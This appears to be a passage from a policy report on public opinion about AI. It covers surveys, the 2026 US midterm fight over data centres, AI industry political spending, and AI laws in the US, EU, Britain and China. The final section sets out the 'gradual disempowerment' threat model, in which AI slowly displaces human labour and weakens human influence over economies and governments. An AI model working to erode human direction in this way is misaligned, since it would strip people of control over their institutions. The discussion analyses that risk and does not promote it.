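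People's idea of democracy may matter more. Pickering and colleagues describe research by König (2023) in which people who judged democracy mainly by its results were more open to AI in politics. People who valued participation were more sceptical, especially of AI with a lot of authority. People with populist views were also more sceptical. This fits the argument about disinterested experts quite well, except that anger at the political elite didn't lead to support for AI.

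Question wording explains much of the remaining disagreement. Support tends to be highest when respondents are asked to compare slow or dishonest people with an AI described as fast, fair or loyal to voters. It is much lower when they are told what happens after the AI makes a mistake, or that it would take decisions away from elected politicians. But wording can't explain everything, since British and Japanese people gave different answers to the same question.

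People can be comfortable with AI delivering public services and still want humans to oversee it. *Citizens Around the World Are Ready for AI-Powered Public Services* (2026) describes a survey in 44 countries by the Boston Consulting Group, which advises governments on technology and so has an interest in the results. In the Middle East and Africa, 78% were comfortable with AI being directly involved in delivering services. Across all countries, nearly two-thirds wanted human oversight. For example, someone might want AI to renew her passport but want a human to correct the mistake if the system confuses her with someone else.

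The demand for oversight is consistent with the AP-NORC poll, in which a large majority wanted AI kept under human control. People also want to know what governments are doing with the technology, according to a report that Hale (2026) covers in *Citizens want the benefits of AI, but they also want to know*.

Meeting these demands would use up some of the savings that made AI attractive. A tax office that wants the option of taking its work back from AI has to keep training auditors it rarely uses, and it needs enough staff to hear appeals properly. None of these surveys asked whether people would pay higher taxes, or wait longer for a refund, to keep those protections.

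## Do voters act on their views of AI at the ballot box?

Long before chatbots, economists found that people whose jobs were at risk from automation voted differently from their neighbours, but the politicians they voted for said little about automation. In the United States midterm elections of 3 November 2026, many candidates campaigned on AI, mostly by attacking data centres. The party that attacked data centres hardest won by a landslide, though it is much less clear that AI helped cause the win.

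### Industrial robots and the vote

In *Political Machinery* (2018), Carl Benedikt Frey, Thor Berger and Chinchih Chen asked whether industrial robots helped Donald Trump win the 2016 presidential election. They estimated each area's exposure to robots from its mix of industries, so an area with many car workers counted as highly exposed if car makers nationwide had installed many robots. They compared exposure with support for Trump, allowing for other explanations such as competition from imports.

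Support for Trump was higher in areas more exposed to robots. The economists calculated that Hillary Clinton would have won Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin, and therefore the presidency, if that exposure hadn't grown in the years before the election. This would have required only a small shift in votes, because Trump won each of those states by less than one percentage point. In Wisconsin, it would have been enough for about 0.4% of voters to switch from Trump to Clinton.

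Results for whole areas can't show who changed their vote. Massimo Anelli, Italo Colantone and Piero Stanig (2021) therefore studied individual voters in 13 western European countries between 1999 and 2015, in *Individual vulnerability to industrial robot adoption increases support for the radical right*. They couldn't rely on people's current jobs, because a man who lost his factory job to a robot and now works as a security guard would look safe from automation. Instead, they used characteristics such as age and education to estimate which jobs each person would probably have had before robots spread. A person's exposure was then:

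exposure = average automatability of those likely jobs × pace of robot adoption in the country that year

People who were more exposed were more likely to support radical-right parties, even after the researchers accounted for other causes such as hostility to immigrants and globalisation.

Neither study shows that these voters wanted fewer robots. Trump's 2016 campaign, like many voters, blamed lost factory jobs on trade and immigration. So automation can change the result of an election without being an issue people vote on, and the winner then has no mandate for any particular automation policy.

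### How data centres became an election issue

In September 2025 Americans were almost evenly split on data centres, with 44% supporting building them and 42% opposed, according to a poll by the news outlet Heatmap cited in Brookings' *Why data centers are a top issue in the 2026 midterms* (2026). By the spring of 2026, seven in ten opposed having one in their local area, according to a Gallup poll described in Truthout's *The GOP Wasn’t the Only Midterms Loser* (2026). The pollsters worded their questions differently, but that doesn't easily explain a rise of almost 30 points in opposition.

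In November 2025, Georgia's voters removed two Republicans from the commission that regulates electricity companies. Broadband Breakfast's *Voters’ Anger at High Electricity Bills and Data Centers* (2025) reports that one of the winning Democrats had accused the commission of "rubber-stamping" higher bills. Data centres use a great deal of electricity, so they fitted easily into an argument about the cost of living. However, Fortune (2025) noted at the time that no exit pollster had asked voters whether they had data centres in mind.

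Many voters oppose AI data centres wherever they are built. In early September 2026, a New York Times and Siena University poll found that 61% of 1,503 likely voters opposed building them anywhere in the country and 34% supported it. People who voted for Trump in 2024 narrowly supported construction, 49% to 47%, according to TechRadar's *Surprise surprise, AI data centers are still incredibly unpopular across the US* (2026).

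Most opponents of data centres give reasons that have little to do with AI. In August 2026, researchers asked 1,000 adults to explain their views in their own words. Environmental damage came up most often (28%), followed by quality of life (15%), distrust of AI and its makers (13%) and utility bills (10%), according to Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026). In the Times/Siena poll, 18% said their biggest worry about data centres was a general distrust or dislike of AI.

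Brookings argues that opposing data centres has become a way for people to express wider fears about AI. A bookkeeper worried about her employer's new software can't do much about it, but she can speak against a building permit at a council meeting. The exit polls offer some support. Voters who thought AI does more harm than good tended to oppose local data centres, while those who expected it to help society were more open to them, according to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026).

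But a data centre also makes noise, uses a lot of water and power, and gives its neighbours very few benefits that people elsewhere don't get. The bookkeeper can help block the one near her house and still use ChatGPT that evening, because the answers come from computers somewhere else. Her opposition to a data centre therefore doesn't show that she would give up AI, let alone that she objects to letting it make decisions.

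### What voters told the exit pollsters

Most of the national exit-poll figures come from one survey of more than 100,000 voters. The research company SSRS conducted it for the Associated Press and the main television networks, using both randomly recruited respondents and volunteers, according to Boston 25 News' *Republicans were punished in the midterms for Trump's economic policies* (2026). So similar figures from NBC, CBS and the Associated Press are not independent confirmation of one another. The survey's margin of error is 0.6 points, but that doesn't cover any bias from using volunteers.

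In the NBC version of the results, 23% of voters called data centres crucial to their vote for Congress and another 33% called them a major factor, as reported by Nazzaro and Frazin, in *Voters fiercely reject data centers*. Asked about a new data centre in their own community, 76% were opposed. On AI more broadly, 57% said it will do more to hurt society than to help, according to The New Republic's *Did Data Centers Make the Difference for Democrats?*. (A Bloomberg report put the "hurt" figure at two-thirds, which may come from an early count.)

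At least 19% of all voters, or a quarter of those against a local data centre, must have opposed it without saying that AI mostly hurts society.

Many more voters gave the highest importance to corruption and prices. The figures for those two are approximate:

| Issue | Crucial to their vote | Crucial or a major factor |
|---|---|---|
| Government corruption | Just over half | About 90% |
| High prices or the cost of living | About half | About 90% |
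| Data centres and AI | 23% | 56% |

AI was unpopular in November, but its salience, or weight in people's voting decisions, was fairly low. Although voters could call every issue crucial, the economy came first and the state of democracy second when they had to pick the most important one, according to CBS News (2026).

News outlets also differed on whether the question asked voters about data centres, AI, or both together. If it combined them, the answers would not distinguish a farmer worried about his well from a programmer worried about her job.

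Someone who honestly calls an issue a major factor may not have changed their vote because of it. A lifelong Democrat who dislikes data centres would have voted Democratic anyway. Most Republicans in the exit poll opposed a data centre in their area too, but they voted overwhelmingly for Republicans. The issue could affect a result only by changing someone's choice or bringing out a person who would otherwise have stayed at home.

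### Local votes on data centres

Local ballot measures come much closer to showing what people want done, because each concerns a single issue. Voters approved restrictions on data centres in 40 of 41 local measures in November. Truthout reports that 11 Ohio municipalities banned data centres outright and seven more tightened the rules. In Alhambra, California, 82% voted for a ban, and in Edgewater, Florida, 77% did.

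A later count by the campaigning news outlet More Perfect Union covers 47 measures, 44 of which passed. In *The midterms’ biggest loser is a political lesson*, Slade, Stockton and colleagues count 265,967 votes, 77% of them for some kind of restriction. Their totals call for some caution because they also write that all but one measure passed, with eight still being counted.

These quarter of a million votes would be under 0.3% of the total if turnout was similar to the previous two midterms, which each drew more than 100 million voters. Residents of places that hold a vote on data centres are also likely to be angry about one already, as with the suburban referendums on Stockholm's congestion charge. But the 77% is almost identical to the 76% of voters nationwide who told the exit pollsters they would oppose a local data centre, so in this case people seem to vote in line with what they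 say they want.

Voters did give something up, since in earlier CBS polling more people thought a data centre would help local tax revenue than thought it would hurt. A town that bans one may have less money for things like school repairs, but its residents can still use AI, so these measures can't show what voters would sacrifice to limit the technology itself.

Some measures sought to require public approval for certain decisions about development, rather than a ban. Earlier in 2026, residents of Port Washington, Wisconsin, voted by 66% to 34% to require public approval before the city could create certain large tax districts, which cities use to help pay for development. Ballotpedia's *Data center-related ballot measures, 2026* also lists a proposal in Janesville, Wisconsin, to require a public vote before the city sells one particular site or approves a large project there. The people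 who backed these measures wanted to keep control of a decision, which is close to what this report calls human direction, but the decision was about land and public money. None of the measures reported here addressed whether software should decide who gets a loan or a prison sentence.

### What the AI money won

Two rival networks of political committees spent heavily on the elections, mostly through super PACs, which can raise and spend unlimited amounts as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future wants light federal regulation that overrides state laws. Its backers include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Public First wants stricter safeguards and gets much of its money from the AI company Anthropic. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* (2026) gives their results shortly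 after the election:

| Network | Spending | Candidates who won |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | At least $54 million | 41 of 48, with two races undecided |
| Public First | More than $63 million | 10 of 17 |

*AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that an independent tracker counted a lower total of $79 million across 68 seats. The tracker may have left out some spending that the groups include in their own figures.

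Leading the Future won 85% of its races and Public First 59%, but these percentages mostly reflect which races they chose. Many of Leading the Future's candidates ran in safe seats, where they would probably have won without help. Both networks also focused mostly on the primaries, where each party picks its candidates. An analysis The Intercept published days before the election found that only 5% of the networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races (cited in HR NEWS, 2026, *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms*).

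Their most expensive fight was over Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had co-written the state's AI safety law. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million opposing him in a Democratic primary in June, while Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety, so the industry's money may have helped one supporter of regulation defeat another.

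Leading the Future lost its biggest gamble in November. Committees linked to it spent $4.8 million supporting Darline Graham, a Republican senator in South Carolina, a state Trump had won by 18 points. She lost to a Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline." *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reports that both networks had otherwise largely stopped backing candidates directly in general elections.

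Campaign spending didn't reliably get candidates to agree with donors on AI policy. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements supporting Byron Donalds for governor of Florida. He won, but he also endorsed state AI rules that the group's donors oppose.

Both networks were probably outspent on data centres, the subject voters heard most about. Democratic campaigns and their allies spent $140 million on advertisements against data centres, according to Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026). That is more than the two networks say they spent in total.

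### Did AI cost Republicans the election?

Republicans had many other reasons to lose. The president's party usually loses seats in a midterm, and early exit polls put Trump's approval at 38%, a record low for a president at that stage. Prices had risen 3.7% in a year, and about two-thirds of voters said his policies had fuelled inflation. Most also thought he was wrong to attack Iran. A second CBS analysis (CBS News, 2026) called the election a referendum on Trump.

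With some races still undecided, Democrats had 54 seats in the Senate and 259 in the House of Representatives, up from the 215 House seats they won in 2024. Disputes over data centres cannot alone explain a nationwide swing of that size, because only part of the country has had one.

Adam Kovacevich, whose policy group wants Democrats to repair their relationship with the technology industry, told Nazzaro and Frazin that calling this an AI election was "just wish-casting". He has a motive for saying so, but advocates of regulation have just as much reason to claim the victory, and neither side's motives settle whether this was an AI election.

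One test of the claim is whether Republicans who supported AI did worse than other Republicans. Newsweek scored every member of Congress from 1 (AI sceptic) to 5 (AI booster) and found that 13 of the 15 House Republicans known to have lost were boosters. It concluded that the lawmakers keenest on AI were the most likely to lose.

The 87% doesn't support that conclusion without a figure for the Republicans who survived. Suppose there were 50 Republican incumbents in close races and 15 of them lost, including 13 boosters. The result would mean very different things depending on how many of the 50 were boosters to begin with (these numbers are invented):

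| Boosters among the 50 | Boosters who lost | Others who lost |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 13 of 30 (43%) | 2 of 20 (10%) |
| 43 | 13 of 43 (30%) | 2 of 7 (29%) |

Supporting data centres looks electorally risky in the first row, but it made almost no difference in the second. Republicans in Congress averaged 3.64 on data centres in Newsweek's scoring, compared with 1.97 for Democrats, so in a year when mostly Republicans lost, most of the losers were likely to be friendly to data centres.

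Newsweek reported that "two of the five" defeated Republican senators, "or 60 percent", had booster scores, but two out of five is 40%. The article also mentions Graham as a third senator because she received the most money from pro-AI donors. Counting her would give 60%, but the score is based on votes and statements, not donations. The article appeared the day after the election, before the full list of losers was known.

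More Perfect Union's tally has a similar problem. The group counted at least 47 winning congressional candidates who had backed a federal pause on building data centres, 17 of whom took seats from Republicans. The tally leaves out candidates who backed a pause and lost, as well as Democrats who won without backing one.

Surveys of individual voters provide better evidence. In the August survey, 48% of people who opposed data centres planned to vote for a Democrat for the House and 25% for a Republican. Opposition to data centres was still linked to voting intention after the researchers accounted for party, ideology and demographics. But the opposition may not have caused the voting intention. Trump had loudly promoted data centres, so people who were turning against him for other reasons, such as the price of petrol, may have turned against data centres as well. John Zaller's theory of political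 cues would predict this.

The most persuasive evidence that data centres changed votes comes from people who live near them. The Economist matched almost 150,000 survey respondents with their nearest data centre, in an analysis reprinted by Hindustan Times as *Data centres are turning Trump voters into Democrats*. Among those living within 2 kilometres of one, the share planning to vote Democratic rose from 54% in May to 61% before the election, while the national share rose from 53% to 55%. About 17% of Trump's 2024 voters in these areas now preferred a Democrat, compared with 6% elsewhere.

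The Economist also used a model to check whether the results reflected who lives near data centres. Until May it found little difference between people living close to one and similar people elsewhere, which makes it more likely that the data centres caused the later gap. Something else that happened in those areas over the summer could also explain it. Few Americans live that close to a data centre. If 3% of voters did, and data centres caused all of the extra five points, the direct effect on the national vote would be only about 0.15 points, enough to change the result only if the race were very close.

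The effect could have reached further through advertising and local news, but that is hard to establish, as New Jersey's 2nd congressional district shows. A company is building a large AI data centre there. The Republican Jeff Van Drew won the district by 17 points in 2024 and lost it by three in 2026. He had supported the project before backing away from it. The winner, Zack Mullock, told The New Republic that his opposition to the project had helped in the county where the data centre is, but he wasn't sure how much it had contributed to his victory. He said voters most often asked him whether he would be a decent human being, with affordability a distant second.

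In some races, voters couldn't act on their view of data centres because both candidates shared it. In Ohio's race for governor, the Democrat Amy Acton wanted a conditional pause on data centres and the Republican Vivek Ramaswamy promised to halt new approvals on his first day in office, according to CBS News' *Data center boom puts Republicans in a bind before midterm elections* (2026). In Texas, Governor Greg Abbott lost after changing sides on the issue. Many voters also agreed with neither party on AI policy. Pew Research Center (2026) put the share at 51% of adults in July. In the Times/Siena poll, 42% trusted Republicans more on data centres and 40% trusted Democrats more.

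Ohio's Senate race gave voters a clearer choice. The Republican incumbent, Jon Husted, had supported tax breaks for data centres, and his Democratic opponent, Sherrod Brown, repeatedly attacked him for it. A Republican campaign memo called the issue an "anchor hanging around Husted's neck", and Brown won. Comparing the two Ohio races county by county would be a fairer test than any national tally, because the same people voted in both on the same day. If data centres lost Husted votes, he should have done worse relative to Ramaswamy in counties where residents were fighting a data centre. Researchers would still have to allow for Brown's popularity as a former senator.

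## How have legislators and governments responded to public opinion on AI?

Elected officials have responded quickly to anger about data centres and fairly quickly to fears for children. Most voters also want stricter rules for the most powerful AI systems, but officials have done much less to regulate those, partly because they have to please other people besides voters.

### Who an official has to please

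A mayor deciding whether to allow a data centre hears from neighbours who fear the noise and water use, from a developer who promises jobs and tax revenue, and perhaps from workers who hope to build it. Levy (2026) reports in *Data center controversies have transformed midterms* that union members often defend projects at packed council meetings, while technology executives rarely do.

Party leaders can press officials to do the opposite of what voters want. In August 2026 President Trump said that if he were a mayor or governor he would "absolutely want" a big data centre, and his administration sees such centres as critical to beating China in AI. A Republican governor who blocks one is therefore defying the president and perhaps some of the party's donors.

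Many officials also feel poorly informed about AI. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 524 local elected officials in 2022 and 504 in 2023. It found that 30% felt well enough informed to make decisions about AI, while 52% did not, and that 57% thought they were unlikely to face such decisions in the next few years.

Republican and Democratic state legislators differ on whose advice about AI matters most. Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, in *How New Issues Become Polarized*, asked state legislators to rank seven groups by how important it was to listen to them on AI. Republicans ranked private companies much higher than Democrats did, and were also more eager to hear from members of the public. Democrats gave more weight to academics, the federal government and international bodies.

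### Do officials agree with the public?

Local officials became more worried about AI at about the same time as the public did. The surveys by Hatz and colleagues took place before and after ChatGPT's release, and support for government regulation grew in both parties:

| Local officials who want AI regulated | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 75% | 84% |
| Republicans | 43% | 68% |
| All | 56% | 74% |

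Officials may have been responding to their voters, but both groups had just seen what ChatGPT could do, so the timing can't show who influenced whom.

State legislators wanted rules even earlier. In the survey by Jacobson and colleagues, from late 2021 and early 2022, 65% said it was better to start regulating AI now than to wait, with no clear difference between the parties. Almost all (96%) supported managing AI carefully, but only 45% would back a law requiring companies to assess the risks of certain AI products. Like the public, legislators agreed most on proposals that imposed the fewest obligations. The parties differed on how strict to be, with 67% of Democrats but only 38% of Republicans preferring formal regulation to looser oversight. Only 129 of the 7,355 legislators invited took part, and those who did may have cared more about AI than their colleagues.

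Many legislators were still undecided about AI in 2026. Axios' *Ohio lawmakers use AI, but are unsure how to regulate it* (2026) describes an anonymous March survey of Ohio legislators in which 38% hadn't decided whether the government should use AI more. Although Trump was trying to stop states from regulating AI, 40% of Republicans wanted states to regulate it, while 28% wanted the federal government to. Only 40 legislators responded, and the percentages fit a group of 25 Republicans and 15 Democrats, so a few different answers would have changed the result.

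British MPs had similar doubts. In 2023, YouGov surveyed 108 of them, about one in six, for a network of AI policy professionals. Appraise's *MP survey 2023* (2023) reports that 44% were optimistic about AI but only 23% felt they understood what it meant for society. The government's policy was to rely on existing regulators to govern AI, but Information Age's *Just 6% of MPs confident in UK regulators to monitor AI* reports that 69% of the MPs had no confidence in them to do so.

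None of these surveys suggests that officials are much less worried about AI than voters. The slow pace of legislation is therefore probably due more to other pressures on officials, and to the difficulty of passing laws, than to their own opinions.

### What Washington did

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. Governors and state attorneys general from both parties objected, and on 1 July the Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1. Senators were less opposed to the idea than the vote suggests. Ted Cruz, the Republican who had championed the ban, voted to remove it after a compromise failed. Winters and Weiland (2025) note in *Debunking The Deregulators* that the ban's supporters went on arguing that state laws would become a patchwork dominated by large Democratic states.

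That December Trump tried to do something similar without Congress. Botero and Zweifel-Keegan describe how his executive order created a task force in the Justice Department to target state AI laws. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so the task force has to persuade judges. The order also called for a federal law to override state ones, with exceptions that included child safety and data-centre infrastructure, two subjects that anger voters.

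Congress passed no major AI law before the midterms. In early September, three senators, including Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar, were negotiating a safety bill. *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus* (LaCasse) links the talks largely to the resignation of an Anthropic researcher who feared that AI was getting out of control. But within a week, *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that the chance to act before the election had almost gone. *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (News From The States, 2026) described a "relatively toothless" measure on electricity costs as the only plausible one.

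On 29 September, Trump and six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. Trump called the accord "morally binding," but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll over the following week, majorities in both parties still wanted stricter regulation. They may have been dissatisfied with the accord or unaware of it.

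### What the states did instead

In 2025, state legislatures considered more than 1,000 AI bills, and 38 states passed about 100 laws between them, according to Jamison and Palacios Figueroa (2026). Most had concrete aims, such as protecting children and consumers. Fortune (2026) reports that legislators have stepped back from broader bills, including attempts to hold developers responsible for biased systems, after governors vetoed or otherwise derailed them as too hard on the industry.

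Observers disagree about whether the states are responding to the public or regulating AI too hastily. The Free State Foundation objects in *State Lawmakers Are Not Waiting for Washington to Regulate AI* (2026) that legislators have had little time to study the costs and benefits. The Institute for Family Studies argues that the state laws offer Congress a guide to what Americans want, and that they aren't the chaotic patchwork the Trump administration describes.

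Three states took different approaches:

| State | Law | Main requirement | In force from |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act | Developers of advanced models must publish risk assessments and report incidents | January 2026 |
| New York | RAISE Act | Developers of the most powerful models must publish safety plans and report serious incidents | January 2027 |
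| Illinois | Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act | AI may not provide therapy or make decisions about it | August 2025 |

Center Forward (2026) explains that California's law also protects employees who report dangers. That law and New York's mainly require developers to disclose what they are doing. Disclosure has long been the easiest kind of AI rule to pass. In 2019, Illinois legislators from both parties backed a law requiring employers to tell applicants and get their consent before using AI to assess video interviews. But two years later, some Republicans voted against requiring companies that rely on such systems to report applicants' race.

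### Governor Abbott's pause

In 2015 Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, signed a law giving large data centres a 20-year exemption from sales tax. In November 2025, at an event with Google, he called the state the "epicenter of AI development." *Greg Abbott lifts Texas data center pause after Gina Hinojosa win* (Mesa, 2026) describes how he changed course in the summer of 2026, when rural communities began fighting projects they feared would strain the power grid and water supply.

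On 30 June Abbott called for an end to the tax break. In August he ordered an audit of every data centre that wanted to connect to the grid, and paused approvals for large new ones to power up. On 21 September he told the state's environmental agency to stop issuing permits for them. In October, campaigners found that an automated filing system had kept approving some construction permits despite the pause, and the agency then suspended 17 of them.

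Gina Hinojosa, Abbott's Democratic opponent, called the pause a scam and predicted that he would lift it the day after the election. Abbott lost on 3 November. Ten days later his office told the agency that the grid operator had finished gathering information, and by 16 November the agency was issuing permits again. The grid operator had heard from 433 of the 465 projects but didn't plan to publish its findings until 10 December. That permits resumed before the audit's findings were public suggests that Abbott had imposed the pause at least partly for the election.

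It is less clear whether changing sides hurt Abbott. Trump wrote that Abbott wouldn't have lost if he hadn't become a Republican "in Name Only" in his last six months (Attack of the Fanboy, *What did Donald Trump say about Greg Abbott's defeat in Texas?*). But *Gina Hinojosa beats Greg Abbott, delivering Democrats' Texas dream* (Radcliffe, 2026) quotes a political scientist who thought Abbott had done nothing in particular wrong except belong to the Republican party. Hinojosa had also campaigned on school funding and household costs (IBTimes UK, *Gina Hinojosa Ends 31 Years of Republican Control in Texas*, 2026).

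In Wisconsin, by comparison, David Crowley, a Democrat running for governor, first opposed any moratorium (a temporary ban) on data centres, then supported one under pressure from his Republican opponent, and won. Crowley and the other late convert had different results, so their party labels seem to explain the outcomes better than their changes of mind, although two races can't settle it.

### What has happened since the election

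KSL's *Data centers took a beating in the midterm elections* cites a count in which 32 of 34 winning candidates for governor supported stricter rules for data centres and 12 supported bans or moratoriums. Most of the new governors don't take office until January 2027, so they have made promises but no policy. The National's *Democrats’ midterm gains put US data centre boom under pressure* (2026) explains that governors appoint utility regulators and influence tax incentives, while local authorities keep important planning powers.

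Hinojosa has promised to halt new projects until Texas passes laws that give communities "a seat at the table," according to The Korea Times' *Texas governor-elect says state will have laws to shield citizens* (2026). She can replace Abbott's directives on her first day, but laws passed in the spring generally wouldn't take effect until September. Twenty-three state senators, including the Republican who chairs the finance committee, already support repealing the tax break.

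States also compete for investment, which will test those promises. An analyst quoted in *AI data centre boom is set for upheaval* (Doan, Ford and Eckhouse) expects some Texas projects without power or permits to move to Louisiana or Oklahoma, or not be built at all. A governor who imposes a ban may therefore lose tax revenue to a neighbouring state.

Later results raised the Democrats' total in the new US Senate to 56 of 100 seats, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. But most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so even if every Democrat agreed, they would need four Republicans. Overriding a Trump veto takes two-thirds of both chambers, which would require 11 Republican senators and about 30 House Republicans. National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* therefore expects hearings to come before laws, and gives the best odds to legislation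 on children's online safety and chip export limits.

In the outgoing Congress, the Senate voted 73 to 25 on 9 November to advance a bill that would change the rules for federal permits and protect households from the energy costs of data centres, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). The bill had been introduced in September, before the election, but the vote came six days after voters had punished the governing party over prices, and few senators wanted to oppose it.

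Legislation on powerful AI is moving more slowly. Lau and colleagues report that members of both parties in the House have formed a group on AI safety. The Democrat Lori Trahan is rewriting a safety bill to override only state laws weaker than the federal one and to require audits when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. Her Republican co-author hasn't agreed to the changes. Some Democrats want a special committee on AI, but several incoming committee leaders have lobbied against it to protect their own powers. The push for tighter limits on chip exports has more momentum, largely because of a scandal at the chip maker Nvidia.

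The White House hasn't had to change its AI policy much. Jones Walker's *AI After The Midterms* (2026) points out that the midterm election leaves Trump's orders in place, including the task force against state laws and a June 2026 order for a voluntary framework with AI developers.

### Europe, Britain and China

The European Union passed its AI Act in 2024. The Act requires that people oversee "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants, and be able to override or stop them. These requirements were due to start in August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, a law in force since 27 July, postponed them to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into certain regulated products.

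The EU law that postponed these duties also bans AI systems that make intimate images of people without their consent, and in August the European Commission gained the power to enforce the EU's rules on general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. But the postponed duties are the ones most concerned with human control. No poll described here suggests that Europeans wanted the delay, and Germans strongly preferred safety to innovation in Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment. Businesses had asked for more time, and the technical standards weren't ready.

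The gap between opinion and law looks wider in Britain. Figueiredo (2026), in *AI-specific regulation backed by four in five UK adults, survey shows*, reports that four in five adults polled wanted the government to require safe design and testing before release. A charity that fights child sexual abuse material commissioned the poll, so respondents may have had that danger in mind. Holmes (2026), a member of the House of Lords who has drafted an AI bill, quotes a research institute's view that British policy is "increasingly out of step with public attitudes." The government's September 2026 update on its AI plans still listed no bill on the most powerful models.

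British politicians have been more active on sexual images and children. TheyWorkForYou's *Preventative regulation for AI-generated sexualised imagery* (2026) records 48 signatures on a letter asking ministers for preventative rules after Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, generated an estimated three million sexualised images. 39 MPs backed a motion about chatbots and children, UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence chatbots* (2026). Both numbers are small in a House of Commons of 650 members, and neither document changes the law.

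A 2025 data law, which received far less attention than Grok, let British organisations use software alone to make more kinds of important decisions about people. Those affected can still ask for a human to step in.

China regulates AI even though it has no competitive national elections. Rules for chatbots that imitate human companions took effect in July 2026. Since 2021, a privacy law has let people refuse decisions about them made by software alone if the effects are serious. A right to human review can therefore exist without pressure from voters, though Chinese citizens can't vote out a government that ignores it.

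### Do officials follow opinion?

Officials follow opinion most closely when voters can see a harm and know which official could stop it. Residents angry about a data centre can blame the governor whose agency issues its permits, but no official has to approve an accounting firm's decision to replace its trainees with software. Although most Americans expect AI to reduce the number of jobs, there has been no comparable rush to prevent job losses. In 2025, two senators proposed requiring companies to report layoffs caused by AI, but this would not prevent the layoffs. In the survey by Hatz and colleagues, 76% of local officials supported retraining, but 58% rejected a universal basic income.

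A law that matches public opinion wasn't necessarily caused by it, because politicians also shape their supporters' views and may pass a popular law for their own reasons. Abbott and Crowley are the best evidence that voters can change officials' positions on AI, because both abandoned a public position during a campaign. Abbott's pause also shows that the effect may last only as long as the campaign.

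The American political system explains part of the gap between public opinion and law on powerful AI. Even when most voters and most legislators want mandatory rules, a bill can fail to get the 60 votes it usually needs in the Senate or the president's signature.

### Do these laws limit what AI may decide?

Statewide and local bans on data centres don't regulate which decisions software may make. Laws on jobs have a similar gap, since retraining helps people after an employer has given their work to AI but doesn't restrict the employer's decision to do so.

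Child-safety laws come a little closer to showing which decisions people want to keep from AI, because some restrict the roles a chatbot can play in a child's life. But adults accept many limits for children that they would resent for themselves, such as a ban on buying alcohol, so support for these laws is weak evidence of the decisions adults would want to keep from AI in their own lives.

Safety laws for powerful models mainly address the sudden loss of human control. The Cato Institute's *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* discusses a draft law from Anthropic that defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Software that gradually took over a welfare office's decisions would probably never reach that threshold. The Cato Institute, which favours limited government,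 also warns that a president could abuse a power to shut down AI models. Control would then pass from companies to the White House, and voters might gain little.

A few laws directly limit delegation to AI. Besides Illinois's law on therapy, a California law passed in 2024 requires a qualified clinician, not software alone, to decide that a patient doesn't need a treatment. Professional associations whose members do that work supported both laws, so the laws may reflect lobbying as much as public demand. In October 2025, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a broader bill that would have stopped employers from relying solely on software to discipline or fire people, objecting that its requirements were too unfocused.

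Local officials also seem less supportive of limits on delegating decisions to AI than of other rules. In the survey by Hatz and colleagues, 80% supported stricter data privacy rules, while 55% supported stricter requirements on AI in judicial decisions.

Weak rules can make it easier to delegate decisions to AI. In 2019 Idaho's legislature voted unanimously to let the public inspect software that scores defendants before trial, but only after dropping a requirement to show that the software was free from bias. In debates over Illinois's law on AI in job interviews, one legislator argued that merely notifying applicants could give employers cover for using AI. Applicants who have consented to the software may find it harder to complain if it rejects them.

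## Could human direction be lost in small steps that nobody votes against?

Tax offices can usually buy software to check returns, and newspapers can usually print articles written by AI, without a new law. Voters therefore never get a chance to reject most changes that move work and decisions from people to machines. Kulveit and colleagues warn that changes like these could lead to gradual disempowerment, a slow loss of human influence.

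### The argument, step by step

They start by asking why economies and governments serve people as well as they do. Part of the reason is that people apply pressure deliberately, by voting, striking or boycotting companies. The rest is that economies and governments need people. Firms make what ordinary people want because those people have money to spend, which they earn mainly by working for firms. In the United States, pay for labour has made up about 60% of the economy for over a century. Governments need people to pay taxes, staff offices and serve in the army, so even a dictator has some reason to educate the population and avoid provoking a revolt.

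AI could remove the need for human workers. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks such as weaving or arithmetic, and workers moved on to other jobs. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to compete with people at nearly every kind of mental work, including the jobs that displaced workers would otherwise move to. A firm that insisted on a person checking every decision would then be slower and more expensive than its rivals. Students would have less reason to train for work that AI might soon do, and employers would have less reason to train them, so skilled people could become scarce before AI was ready to replace them.

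Governments would automate for similar reasons, since software runs all night and doesn't take bribes. In culture, AI would produce more of the news and entertainment, and some people would turn to it for friendship. Opting out would get harder as more of other people's social lives took place through AI.

A government that lives off taxes on AI companies loses little revenue if its citizens are ill or badly educated. Political scientists have described something similar in "rentier states", which live off income such as oil money. These governments can fund themselves without taxing most citizens and buy the loyalty of the army and the elite, so they have less reason to listen to anyone else.

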